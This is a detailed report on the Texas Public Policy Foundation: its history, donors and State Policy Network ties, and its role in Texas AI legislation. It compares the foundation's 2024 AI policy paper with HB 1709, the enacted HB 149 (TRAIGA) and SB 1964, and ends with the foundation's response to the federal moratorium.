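# The Texas Public Policy Foundation and Texas AI Regulation

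## The foundation, its funding and its technology programme

The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) is a conservative, free-market think tank in Austin, the capital of Texas. It publishes research, testifies before the state legislature, sues government agencies and holds a yearly policy conference for lawmakers. TPPF backed the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), a state law that limits what companies and public bodies may do with AI, although many groups with a similar outlook had opposed the first version. Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

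### Origins and leadership

James Leininger, a San Antonio physician whose company sold specialty hospital beds, and Fritz Steiger, a businessman, founded the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) in 1989. (Its tax return gives 1987 as the year of formation, but TPPF counts its anniversaries from 1989.) TPPF's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) described the founders' aim as a "Heritage Foundation for Texas", after the large conservative think tank in Washington. In an interview for TPPF's *Veritas 20th Anniversary Issue* (2009), Leininger remembered its first causes as limited government, school choice, property rights and "tort reform", meaning limits on lawsuits and damages. A hostile column in the Texas Observer, *The Money Behind Texas' Most Influential Think Tank* (2014), presented school vouchers as the main cause and described years of obscurity in a San Antonio warehouse with two employees.

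TPPF's own accounts disagree about when it moved from San Antonio to Austin, but 2003 is the better date. The anniversary magazine says the San Antonio office closed in July 2002. However, Brooke Rollins, who became president only in January 2003, announced the move in the undated release *Foundation Moves Headquarters to Austin*. Rollins came from Governor Rick Perry's staff and told the Texas Tribune (2015) that she found $9,000 in the bank and no money for the payroll.

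Rollins ran TPPF for about fifteen years. Her successor, Kevin Roberts, left in 2021 to lead the Heritage Foundation, and Greg Sindelar, on the staff since 2007, has been chief executive since then. Rollins worked in the first Trump White House, and in 2021 she and other alumni of that administration set up a think tank, the America First Policy Institute. When she became agriculture secretary in 2025, Sindelar took over as the institute's interim president while remaining TPPF's chief executive. Ted Cruz headed a TPPF centre on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, before he became a US senator. TPPF also sat on the advisory board of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term. These ties are good evidence that TPPF has political access, but they show very little about its views on AI.

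The Texas Tribune, which disclosed that TPPF is a sponsor, described it as the leading outside group seeking to influence state policy. Sylvester Turner, a Democratic legislator, acknowledged its influence and agreed with it on criminal justice. Some Republicans were angrier, and TPPF was quarrelling in public with these allies long before AI came up. In 2013 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing TPPF, wrote that the state budget would grow by 26 percent, while most budget experts put the growth at 8 or 9 percent. Perry, a close ally, said the group's research needed "remedial work". TPPF stood by its numbers and blamed the newspaper's use of them.

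### Money and donors

The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), the latest tax return found, covers 2024. TPPF reported 115 employees, revenue of $28,675,370, over 99 percent of it from gifts, and expenses of $26,176,618. Its revenue in 2013 was $5.3 million, according to ProPublica's *Texas Public Policy Foundation*, a page that collects the group's filings. For 2024, TPPF declared $285,065 in lobbying expenses, about 1 percent of its spending. That figure understates its work on legislation because federal tax law does not count nonpartisan research, or technical advice that a committee requests in writing, as lobbying.

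The foundation's donors are mostly secret. The public copy of its tax return has the word "RESTRICTED" in place of their names. The most complete list dates from 2010, when someone posted it by mistake on GuideStar, a database of charities. The Texas Observer published its contents in *Revealed*, showing 129 donors who gave a total of $4.7 million. Koch Industries gave $159,834 and a Koch foundation about $70,000 more. The power company Luminant and its two sister companies gave $110,000, ExxonMobil $10,000, and Chevron and ConocoPhillips $5,000 each. Critics usually cite these donors, but Pew Charitable Trusts gave more than any of them, contributing $354,420 for TPPF's work on criminal justice reform, a cause the foundation shares with progressives.

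Tim Dunn, an oilman from Midland in west Texas, gave TPPF $43,000 in 2010. He has also funded Empower Texans, a more openly political group that a former TPPF vice president founded. Dunn was vice chairman of TPPF's board through 2022 and has been an ordinary director since, one of 18 voting members at the end of 2024. Unlike a donation, a board seat carries formal power over the organisation. No source found for this report connects Dunn to the technology programme in particular.

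On an archived *Donate* page, the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) said that it does no contract research and takes no money meant to influence a study's outcome. In a more recent description of itself, TPPF repeats that it does not accept "contributions to influence the outcomes of its research". On the *Donate* page, it also promised to spend gifts "in accordance with donor wishes". Together, these commitments allow donors to choose a research subject without influencing the findings. Earmarking is common. At the end of 2024, $14.5 million of TPPF's $27.0 million in net assets carried donor restrictions of some kind.

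Critics doubt that TPPF keeps its research independent of its donors. Melinda Hasting, a TPPF vice president from 1996 to 1998 who later broke with the conservative movement, told the Texas Observer that the group used to pitch research to companies by saying it would benefit their industry. TPPF replied that it no longer worked that way, if it ever had. The Observer also found that donors of $250,000 or more could attend board meetings and make suggestions. Its 2014 column cited a grant application in which TPPF sought $40,000 to "prove" that its plan for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, would work. This is the most awkward example for TPPF because it stated the result before doing the research. But the columnist admitted that a strict exchange of money for policy is hard to establish, and the examples concern energy and health care, not technology.

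The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog critical of corporate lobbying, reported in an article carried by Common Dreams (2013) that Google gave TPPF money in 2013. Google had voluntarily disclosed some of its grants, without amounts. The 2010 list includes two telecommunications companies, Verizon ($47,450) and Time Warner Cable ($10,000). Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) does not list TPPF, although it lists several other free-market groups, including the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The document covers only the recipients of the largest contributions from Google's policy team, so Google may have given TPPF a smaller amount.

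Grantmakers' own tax filings fill part of the gap. Grantable's *Texas Public Policy Foundation*, a commercial compilation of such filings, lists $28.2 million in grants from 99 funders, nearly all of it from 2022 to 2024. The Hook Family Foundation gave the most, $4.8 million, and no technology company is among the top 25. But TPPF took in about $73.9 million in contributions over those three years, so about 60 percent came from donors missing from the compilation, which would not include a company that gave directly. Some of the listed funders, such as Donors Trust, pass on other people's money, which hides the original source. Nobody outside TPPF can tell from these records whether a technology company, or a rival of one, paid for any of its work on AI.

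### The State Policy Network

TPPF belongs to the State Policy Network, a national association of free-market think tanks that work on state policy. The evidence for its membership is second-hand. It comes from InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, and from the Center for Media and Democracy, which is on the other side of politics. No membership page from the network itself turned up, but TPPF's own publications show a long relationship. In the foundation's anniversary magazine, John Andrews, its chief executive in 1993 and 1994, recalled keeping in touch with the founders through the network. Entities associated with the network gave TPPF $544,307 in 2010, over a tenth of the total on the leaked list.

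Membership in the network commits a group to a shared preference for markets and small government, and brings contacts and sometimes funding. It does not oblige a member to take the network's side on a bill, as other members' opposition to TRAIGA shows. Another member's view of AI regulation therefore may not match TPPF's.

### How Texas makes law

The Texas Legislature meets in regular session for 140 days from January of each odd-numbered year, though the governor can call special sessions in between. Much of the preparation happens between regular sessions, when the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, and the speaker of the House give committees subjects to study, called interim charges, and the committees hold hearings on them. The Texas Senate Committee on State Affairs' *Interim Report* (2024), for example, covers fifteen charges, the first of which concerned threats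 to elections from "Big Tech" and foreign entities. When a committee hears a bill during a session, each witness registers for it, against it or "on" it, which is neutral. People can register a position without speaking. Testimony at an interim hearing can show what TPPF wanted from lawmakers, but only a registration or a statement on a particular bill shows that it supported that bill.

### Technology policy before AI

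TPPF ran its technology work through a campaign called Better Tech for Tomorrow. Its leading figures were Zach Whiting, a former Iowa state senator who became TPPF's senior fellow for technology policy, and David Dunmoyer, the campaign director. The campaign worked on privacy first and later produced the group's 2024 paper on AI.

In 2023 the legislature passed HB 4, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act. It lets Texans see, correct and delete the personal data that a company holds on them, and refuse its sale or its use for targeted advertising. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals have no private right to sue under it. Companies get a 30-day cure period to fix a violation before the state can seek penalties. The Texas Public Policy Foundation praised the act as the strongest data privacy protection in the country. That claim is generous, since California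 has a dedicated privacy agency and lets people sue over some data breaches. Sindelar called the act a "digital bill of rights" and credited Senator Bryan Hughes and Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who went on to write TRAIGA. The foundation's statement is firm evidence of its position but much weaker evidence of its influence, because advocacy groups routinely present laws they like as wins.

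HB 20, from 2021, was a far more contentious law. It forbids social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to remove or demote posts because of the viewpoint in them. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued together with another industry group. They argued that a platform's choice of what to carry is itself speech, which the First Amendment protects from the state. The law then went back and forth:

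- In December 2021 a federal judge in Austin blocked it.
- In May 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, let it take effect, and the Supreme Court blocked it again later that month.
- In September 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld it, rejecting the argument that content moderation is protected speech.
- In July 2024 the Supreme Court, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, set that judgment aside and told the lower courts to work through the law's full range of applications.

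Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority in *Moody*, went further than the order required. She wrote that compiling a feed of other people's posts is expressive activity, and that a state may not interfere with it merely to get a better balance of views. Texas now has to take that reasoning into account in any law that regulates what a technology company's product may express.

A search found no statement by TPPF for or against HB 20. Hughes, whom Sindelar thanked for his work on HB 4, sponsored HB 20 in the Senate, but that does not show that the group supported HB 20.

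The campaign also covered foreign technology. In written testimony to a Texas House committee under Representative Cole Hefner, Dunmoyer warned that hostile foreign entities threaten the state's economy, intellectual property and critical infrastructure. His main example was water utilities, which were putting their systems online faster than they were learning to defend them. Recent attacks elsewhere in the country had exposed this weakness, and Dunmoyer added that AI makes defence harder still. He also criticised government's approach to infrastructure security as "reactionary" and fragmented, and TPPF asked the state to do more and act sooner.

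The privacy statement suggests how a free-market group could arrive at this position, by reasoning that TPPF's founders might have recognised. Sindelar spoke of "greater ownership and control" over personal information and called online privacy a matter of civil liberties. If personal data belong to the person, a company that takes them without permission violates that person's property rights, and a law to stop it protects a market right. Many free-market thinkers would reject the premise that people own their data. They would regard the exchange of data for a free service as an ordinary contract, and a privacy statute as a cost that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. The security argument does not depend on a theory of property, since even advocates of very small government usually leave defence against foreign enemies to the state.

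The way HB 4 works may have made it easier to accept, too. TPPF had campaigned against what it saw as excessive lawsuits since its first years, and a privacy law that only the attorney general can enforce creates no new work for plaintiffs' lawyers. (That is a guess from the fit between the two; Sindelar's statement has nothing on enforcement.)

Politics was probably another reason for TPPF's interest in technology. By 2024 the Texas Senate was listing "Big Tech" beside foreign powers as a possible threat to elections. By then TPPF had also moved, under Rollins and her successors, from mainly publishing research to working directly with legislators on bills. Sindelar has said that policy change rests on relationships and that "just producing research wasn't enough". This approach gave TPPF reason to take up subjects its allies in the legislature cared about, and in those years they cared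 a good deal about large technology companies.

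## What the 2024 paper asked for and what the bills contained

TPPF published its main statement on AI policy, *Promise and Peril* (Whiting and Dunmoyer 2024), in November 2024, two months before the 2025 legislative session. *Promise and Peril* urged Texas to pass a comprehensive AI law that session and set out what the law should contain. Two bills followed, HB 1709 and HB 149, but only HB 149 became law.

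### The case for a state law

Whiting and Dunmoyer started from human dignity, by which they meant that technology is a tool that should serve people. They concluded that technology should never "surpass human intelligence", even if that view invites the charge of "specism", or bias in favour of one's own species. (Larry Page, then head of Google, reportedly made that charge against Elon Musk in 2013.) Whiting and Dunmoyer welcomed AI that augments people and called AI that surpasses or replaces them "in a word, bad".

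That is a strong statement for a free-market group, but the proposals do not implement it. Whiting and Dunmoyer did not include building an AI smarter than people among the uses they wanted to ban, and they opposed California's SB 1047, a bill aimed at the largest models. The statement reads more as a moral premise than as a request to lawmakers.

Technology companies usually argue that any rules should come from Congress, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Whiting and Dunmoyer agreed that uniform rules would be preferable but found the argument "unpersuasive", because Congress had already failed to act on privacy and children's online safety. They thought a good Texas law could produce uniformity by serving as a model for other states. This works only if the other states copy Texas and not Colorado or California. They also distrusted the companies' motives, arguing that firms publish fine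 principles while working against actual bills, and may favour a federal law because they could shape it to keep startups out.

Another objection is that existing law on fraud, product liability, discrimination and deceptive trade already covers AI. Whiting and Dunmoyer replied that even if it does, it is hard to tell who is liable, who enforces the rules and what the penalties are. They considered adding AI to the definitions in existing statutes, but feared that this would miss some areas of law and leave several enforcers in place. Their argument is about clarity, and they did not name a harm that existing law fails to reach.

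### The requests

The paper recommended a risk-based law, with stricter rules where harm is more likely or more severe. It used two existing laws as examples. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, bans the worst uses and allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, placed duties on the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Whiting and Dunmoyer wrote that using these examples was "not an endorsement", but they borrowed heavily. Of the eight uses they wanted to ban, all except child sexual abuse material have close counterparts on the EU's list, including social scoring, manipulation and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces.

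Their main requests were these:

- **Notice:** companies should tell people conspicuously when they are dealing with AI. Asking for consent would be better, and a system that can explain itself better still.
- **Data rights:** people should have the same kind of rights over their data as under HB 4, and be able to keep it out of AI training.
- **Duties for high-risk systems:** developers should state the intended uses and set up a central system for reporting harms. Deployers should have a risk management policy, carry out impact assessments (written reviews of a system's likely harms) and let people appeal.
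- **Audits:** AI systems should undergo audits, ideally by third parties.
- **General-purpose AI:** models such as ChatGPT should meet "minimum safeguards", for which federal technical standards could serve as a guide.
- **Enforcement:** the attorney general should enforce the law, as with HB 4, and companies should get a cure period. Individuals should have no private right of action, because lawsuits would clog the courts and undo decades of tort reform.
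- **Preemption:** state law should override local AI rules.

They also suggested that lawmakers consider a regulatory sandbox, and that companies following recognised standards should enjoy a presumption of reasonable care.

Whiting and Dunmoyer objected to the EU act and SB 1047 because both impose heavy disclosure and reporting before a company trains a model or puts it on the market. They said SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have required developers to show that a model lacked hazardous capabilities before training it. They cited the AI company Anthropic's suggestion, made about an early version of the bill, that companies should write their own safety protocols and be liable for any catastrophe they cause. But several of their own requests would also require paperwork before release, and they did not say how much is reasonable. The Texas Public Policy Foundation presented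 the result as "light-touch" guardrails, but Whiting and Dunmoyer also wanted any AI bill to be the strongest consumer protection bill in the nation, and it is hard to see how one law could be both.

### HB 1709, the first bill

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Capriglione filed as HB 1709 in December 2024, contained most of the duties on that list but exempted small businesses. The main duties applied to high-risk systems, meaning those that were a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision" about a consumer. The bill named 13 areas for such decisions, including employment, lending, housing, health care and criminal sentencing.

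An AI system's output counted as a substantial factor only if it was likely to alter the outcome and weighed more than any other factor. If an AI score counted for 40 percent of a decision and an interview for 60 percent, the system would not have been high-risk.

HB 1709 required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as discrimination that state or federal law already forbids. Developers also had to give each deployer a written report on the system's proper uses, known limits, performance and training data. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change, and keep the records for at least three years. Before or during an interaction with a high-risk system, consumers had to be told that they were dealing with AI, what it might decide and which factors it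 would use. They could appeal a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and ask for an explanation.

Even this bill left out some of TPPF's requests. It let deployers hire a third party to write their impact assessments but did not require an outside audit. It had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. The closest provision required developers to keep detailed records of the data used to train generative AI. The bill gave consumers the right to know whether an AI system would use their personal data, and to refuse the sale of that data for AI before anyone collected it, but no general right to keep it out of training.

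The long list of bans covered manipulation, social scoring, identifying people from biometric data and scraped images, inferring traits such as religion or political opinion from biometrics, and exploiting personal characteristics to cause harm. Some bans applied to effects as well as aims. The manipulation ban covered techniques with "the objective or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Another covered any system "capable of producing" child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes, which might have included an image generator whose maker had tried to prevent such images.

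Under HB 1709, the attorney general had to give a company 30 days to fix a violation. After that, the fine was $50,000 to $100,000 for each ordinary violation, and $80,000 to $200,000 for a banned use or a violation that could not be fixed. The bill did not create a private right of action, but it fell short of what TPPF wanted because it did not rule one out. It also set up a ten-member council, which the paper had not proposed, with power to adopt rules, including standards for ethical AI development.

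### HB 149, the law Texas passed

After attacks from critics including other free-market groups, Capriglione dropped this design and filed HB 149 under the same name in March 2025. The enacted *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has no high-risk category. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. Small companies are not exempt, but the law requires far less of anyone than the earlier design would have.

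Nobody, public or private, may develop or deploy an AI system:

- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as a race, sex or religion
- with the sole intent of infringing someone's rights under the US Constitution.

HB 149 also forbids developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, or intentionally offering one that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child. Two further bans, on social scoring and on some biometric identification without consent, apply only to government bodies. HB 1709 would have barred private companies from assigning social scores.

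The two bills differ mainly on intent. "Sole intent" is an especially high bar, since a developer with any genuine second purpose could argue that the ban doesn't apply. Under HB 149, a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) is "not sufficient by itself" to show intent to discriminate. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had complained when he signed his state's act that it regulated results regardless of intent. Whiting and Dunmoyer reported his complaint without taking a side.

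The duty to disclose also shrank. HB 149 requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, and health care providers to tell patients when they use one in their care. It does not require shops or banks to tell customers when they are talking to one.

Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149, and only after a 60-day cure period. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. The bill presumes that a defendant used reasonable care. It protects a company whose system someone else misuses, and one that finds its own violation through testing. State agencies can also penalise or suspend their licensees once a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends it.

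The law lets approved companies test AI systems in a sandbox for up to 36 months without the usual licences, though the bans still apply. Its advisory council has seven members and cannot issue binding rules.

According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 149*, the House committee's version of H.B. 149 also banned the use of AI to censor people for their political views, including on online platforms. TPPF's paper had not recommended such a ban, and the enacted law does not contain one.

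| | Whiting and Dunmoyer | HB 1709 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers; small firms left open | Larger companies; small businesses exempt | Anyone doing business or offering AI in Texas |
| Notice to users | Always | For high-risk systems | From government agencies and health care providers |
| Impact assessments | Yes | Yearly, by deployers | None |
| Third-party audits | Preferred | None | None |
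| General-purpose AI | Minimum safeguards | Records of training data | None |
| Banned uses | Eight examples, mostly as in the EU | Six, some based on effect | Fewer for companies; most turn on intent |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Private right of action | No | Neither created nor barred | Barred |
| Cure period | Yes, length open | 30 days | 60 days |
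| Penalty per violation | "Strong", no amounts | $50,000 to $200,000 | $10,000 to $200,000 |
| Sandbox | Worth considering | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months |
| Council | No request | Ten members, can make rules | Seven members, advisory |
| Local AI rules | Preempted | Preempted for high-risk systems | Preempted |

### An example from hiring

Suppose a large employer in Texas uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 job applicants, half of them women. The tool rejects 300 of the men (60 percent) and 400 of the women (80 percent). Neither the employer nor the tool's maker wanted this to happen.

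Whiting and Dunmoyer discussed a similar case, in which a résumé tool rejects a 54-year-old woman from Mongolia. The rejection was illegal if the reason was her age, sex or national origin, but the reason may have been her English, an old conviction or a real mismatch of skills. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can see inside the tool. Under their proposals, the employer would have to notify applicants, assess the tool's impact and hear appeals, while the maker would have to state what the tool is for. An audit could reveal the gap between 60 and 80 percent. They left the question of whether the gap alone should be unlawful to existing civil rights law.

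Their own evidence suggests that such duties can fail in practice. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but a Cornell study that Whiting and Dunmoyer cited looked at 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. (Some of those employers may not have used a tool that the law covers.)

HB 1709 listed employment among its consequential decisions, but its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", so a court would have had to decide whether a job applicant counted as a consumer. If applicants did count, and the hiring tool's output outweighed every other factor, the employer would have owed them reasonable care and had to complete a yearly impact assessment, and the tool's maker would have had to supply its report. An unequal result alone would not have violated the bill, which covered only discrimination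 that was already unlawful. But the bill itself did not require proof of intent. Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, can treat an unjustified gap in results as unlawful without intent, and such a gap would also have counted as discrimination under HB 1709.

Under HB 149, the employer does not have to tell applicants about the tool, test it or keep records on it, and the maker does not have to give the employer a report. The 20-point gap is not by itself a violation. The attorney general would need more evidence, such as an email showing that the employer chose the tool in order to hire fewer women. Because knowing about a result is not the same as intending it, it is less clear whether the employer would break the law by continuing to use the tool after learning of the gap.

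HB 149 lets the attorney general demand information after receiving a complaint through an online form for consumers, but it repeats the definition of "consumer" that excludes people acting in an employment context. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no clear way to start an investigation under the act. She could still bring a federal claim under Title VII, but she would first have to find out about the tool.

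Colorado has also retreated, though not as far, from its first AI law, which supplied much of the model for HB 1709. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) dates the law's repeal and replacement to 14 May 2026. The original never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), and the narrower replacement applies from 1 January 2027. In hiring, the replacement requires employers to give notice that they use an AI tool and, after a rejection, to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then seek to correct wrong data. HB 149 requires none of this from private employers in Texas.

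### What survived

TPPF got nearly everything it had asked for on enforcement. The attorney general is the only one who can sue, companies have time to fix violations, individuals cannot sue under the act, and cities cannot write AI rules of their own. The sandbox survived too. The presumption of reasonable care became more generous than Whiting and Dunmoyer had suggested, because a company no longer has to follow any standard to benefit from it. (Relying on one enforcer also ties the law to whoever holds the office. A Democrat, Nathan Johnson, won it in November 2026, as reported in Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*.)

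The notice requirement and the bans survived in a much weaker form. Impact assessments, audits, risk management policies, appeals, safeguards for general-purpose AI and the new data rights were all dropped. HB 149's data provisions kept little more than a duty on firms that process personal data for others to help keep it secure when an AI system handles it. The law therefore kept far more of the requests that limit companies' exposure than of those that would have required work from them. Overall, the paper's requests were much closer to HB 1709 than to HB 149.

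The overlap does not prove that TPPF caused any of these provisions. HB 4, which Capriglione had also worked on, already had the same enforcement model. HB 1709's definition of a consequential decision resembles Colorado's, and its ban on manipulation resembles the EU's, so Capriglione could have taken both directly from those laws, as Whiting and Dunmoyer did. Showing influence would require other evidence, such as a draft that changed after TPPF commented on it or a legislator who credited the group with a particular clause.

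## Testimony, allies and opponents, from the first draft to the federal moratorium

### The draft and HB 1709

Capriglione circulated a draft in October 2024, and in November, before he had filed either bill, TPPF put him on a panel about AI policy. Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, reported that he was still working on the text and hoped to create a model for other Republican states. Whiting said Texas should not wait for Congress. Dunmoyer promised that TPPF would work for the "most pro-innovation, pro-consumer AI bill in the country". Capriglione also talked to Dunmoyer on TPPF's *Rebel Tech* podcast about how lawmakers and industry would work together.

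TPPF clearly had access to the sponsor, but no formal TPPF position on the draft or on HB 1709 turned up. The bill never reached a House committee, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*, so there is no witness list, which would normally show whether TPPF took one. The closest thing to a position is the 2024 paper, which recommended most of the duties in HB 1709.

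Other free-market groups openly opposed the draft. Before the session, 24 people signed a letter to Texas legislators, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. The signers included staff of R Street, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group that Charles and David Koch founded. The signers argued that the draft copied California and Colorado, did too little to protect open-source developers, and would hurt small firms most, favouring "Big Tech". They wanted Texas to apply existing law or follow Utah's lighter rules.

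TPPF did not sign the letter, but this is weak evidence that it supported the draft, since the organisers may never have asked it to sign. Old donor lists are also a poor guide to TPPF's position on AI. Koch Industries was among its larger donors in 2010, yet the Kochs' own advocacy group took the other side. At least eight of the groups behind the letter were state-level think tanks, such as the James Madison Institute in Florida and the Pelican Institute in Louisiana. No membership list was found to confirm which of them belonged to the State Policy Network.

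NetChoice, the trade association that had sued over HB 20, was friendlier at first. Its early press release, *Texas Lawmakers Should Consider Balanced AI Rules to Protect Texans and Innovation*, called Capriglione's proposal "a good start" but said some provisions would stifle development. By January 2025, the criticism was national. Fortune (2025) reported warnings that HB 1709 could outlaw models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also quoted Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, calling the bill "state-level overreach".

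Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* attributed Capriglione's March rewrite to criticism from business and free-market groups. Fellow Republicans had also found the Colorado-style text too restrictive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025). Neither article credits TPPF with a role in the rewrite. The evidence is stronger that the bill's opponents changed the text. They objected to specific provisions, Capriglione removed many of them, and Americans for Prosperity thanked him for it. TPPF's public record contains no comparably direct link to a change in the bill.

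### HB 149 and SB 1964 in the legislature

Capriglione chaired the House committee that heard HB 149 on 26 March 2025. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List HB 149* (2025) lists three people who spoke for the bill: a representative of the advocacy group Cicero Action, a man who spoke for himself, and Dunmoyer. Only James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity spoke against it. The Texas Association of Business and TechNet, a technology trade group, testified as neutral, so organised business no longer opposed the bill at the hearing.

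The Texas Legislature's *Witness List SB 1964* (2025) shows that Dunmoyer was the only speaker on 3 April in favour of SB 1964, Senator Tan Parker's companion bill on AI in government. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* requires the state's technology department to write a code of ethics and minimum standards for state agencies and local governments. The strictest rules are for "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are meant to make or control decisions about a person's access to government services. Under these standards, officials must document such a system's security risks and performance before they deploy it and whenever they materially change it. The state agency or its vendor must also write a confidential impact assessment. The agency can cancel the contract of a vendor that breaks the rules and does not fix the problem.

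These duties resemble the ones Capriglione had just dropped for private companies, but SB 1964 reaches further than HB 1709 did in one respect. Under HB 1709, an AI system's output had to outweigh every other factor in a decision, while under SB 1964 it can be enough that the output could change the result. A free-market group can consistently support both SB 1964 and a light law for business, because it may well want to restrain the state more than companies. But one such group, Texas Policy Research, which rates Texas bills against limited-government principles, recommended a No vote on the bill in its paper *SB 1964*.

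The House passed HB 149 146 to 3 on 23 April. The Texas Public Policy Foundation welcomed the vote the same day, praising the bill's sandbox, regulatory certainty and protection against expensive lawsuits. Dunmoyer called it a "responsible, light touch framework" and credited "years of work" by Capriglione and hundreds of stakeholders. He did not credit TPPF with any particular provision.

Only two people, Dunmoyer and a lawyer named Dominic Cruciani, spoke for HB 149 at the Senate hearing on 1 May. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List HB 149* (2025) for that day lists Cruciani as representing himself, but TPPF promoted his appearance on its website in *Houston LLC Chair Dominic Cruciani Testifies in Support of HB 149*, without explaining the initials "LLC". Cruciani told senators that the bill "installs a new sheriff in this digital town", and Dunmoyer used almost the same phrase to the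 Texas Tribune. The shared wording suggests that they prepared together. If so, the bill had less independent support at the hearing than the two separate names imply.

Dunmoyer argued at the hearing that other states had "moved fast and broke things legislatively" and were losing businesses as a result, Texas Scorecard reported. Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed, an advocacy group that was neutral on the bill, worried that harmful practices in the sandbox might go unnoticed until they had hurt people. She suggested letting the state's new AI council examine participants. The enacted law requires participants to report every quarter and lets the council recommend removing them, but does not explicitly give the council power to examine them.

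The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* records that the Senate passed the bill 31–0 on 23 May and that the House accepted the Senate's changes 121–17 a week later. SB 1964 passed the Senate 31–0 and the House 104–6, and became law two days before Governor Abbott signed HB 149. With these margins, any one witness is unlikely to have decided the outcome. If TPPF made a difference, it probably did so earlier, when Capriglione was deciding what to write, a stage that witness lists do not cover.

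### The objections to HB 149

Much of the free-market criticism concerned the ban on political censorship that the bill still contained at the time. Czerniawski (2025) told the House committee that the ban would extend discrimination law in a way that infringed companies' own First Amendment rights, and would directly contradict the Supreme Court's ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice*. NetChoice said the bill would reopen the fight over HB 20. I found no reply from TPPF on this point. Americans for Prosperity had moved from opposed to neutral by the Senate hearing, though the witness list gives no reason.

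NetChoice also complained that the bill's "unclear definition of 'intent'" would make developers liable for illegal output that users had prompted. The enacted law addresses the concern about users by protecting a defendant when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. It still does not define intent, so a company cannot know in advance what evidence would count against it. Dunmoyer told the Texas Tribune that the bill gave industry "clear rules of the road and protection against a litigious hellscape". The ban on private lawsuits supports his claim about litigation, but he assumed the clarity that NetChoice disputed.

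In *HB 149 Legislative Priority*, Texas Policy Research objected to the bill's cost and recommended voting No unless legislators amended it. It cited estimates of $25 million through August 2027, more than $10 million a year after that, and 20 new state employees, 12 of them in the attorney general's office. It wanted a cap on the new council's budget, an exemption for non-commercial open-source developers and lighter rules for small firms, none of which is in the final law. The analysis is not fully reliable, since it states that the committee had removed the sandbox, which survived. But the cost estimates came from the state's budget board, and no TPPF response to them was found.

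Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin and a critic from outside the free-market camp, liked the bill's focus on real harms but told the Texas Tribune that its enforcement would be weak unless citizens could sue. TPPF's Dunmoyer responded, at least indirectly, by pointing to the online portal where Texans would be able to complain to the attorney general. A complaint is a poor substitute for a lawsuit because the attorney general decides whether to act on it. The law also gave his office until 1 September 2026 to open the portal, eight months after the bans took effect.

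### The moratorium memo

In May 2025, before HB 149 passed, Republicans in the US House added a federal moratorium to that year's budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or AI systems. Government Technology reported that this would make TRAIGA unenforceable.

TPPF responded with a short memo, *state AI policy preemption* (2025). It agreed that states like California and Colorado were "burying the industry in red tape", to China's advantage, and that Congress should restrain them. But it objected that the moratorium would also restrict Texas, and asked for "a more tailored approach" that would spare states trying to follow the AI agenda of President Trump and Vice President Vance.

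The memo's main example of what to block was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed eight months earlier. The hostility to Colorado is more surprising because Whiting and Dunmoyer had borrowed from Colorado's law for their own requests only six months before.

TPPF's description of the Texas bills does not quite match what the legislature enacted:

- TPPF wrote that the bills prohibit AI developed "with the sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material, social scoring, surveillance and other violations of rights. In HB 149 that test applies only to constitutional violations and some sexual content, and the ban on social scoring does not bind companies.
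- It contrasted the Texas bills with "onerous pre-deployment, testing, and licensing requirements". That is fair to HB 149. SB 1964, however, requires assessments before deployment, and the memo does not mention them.
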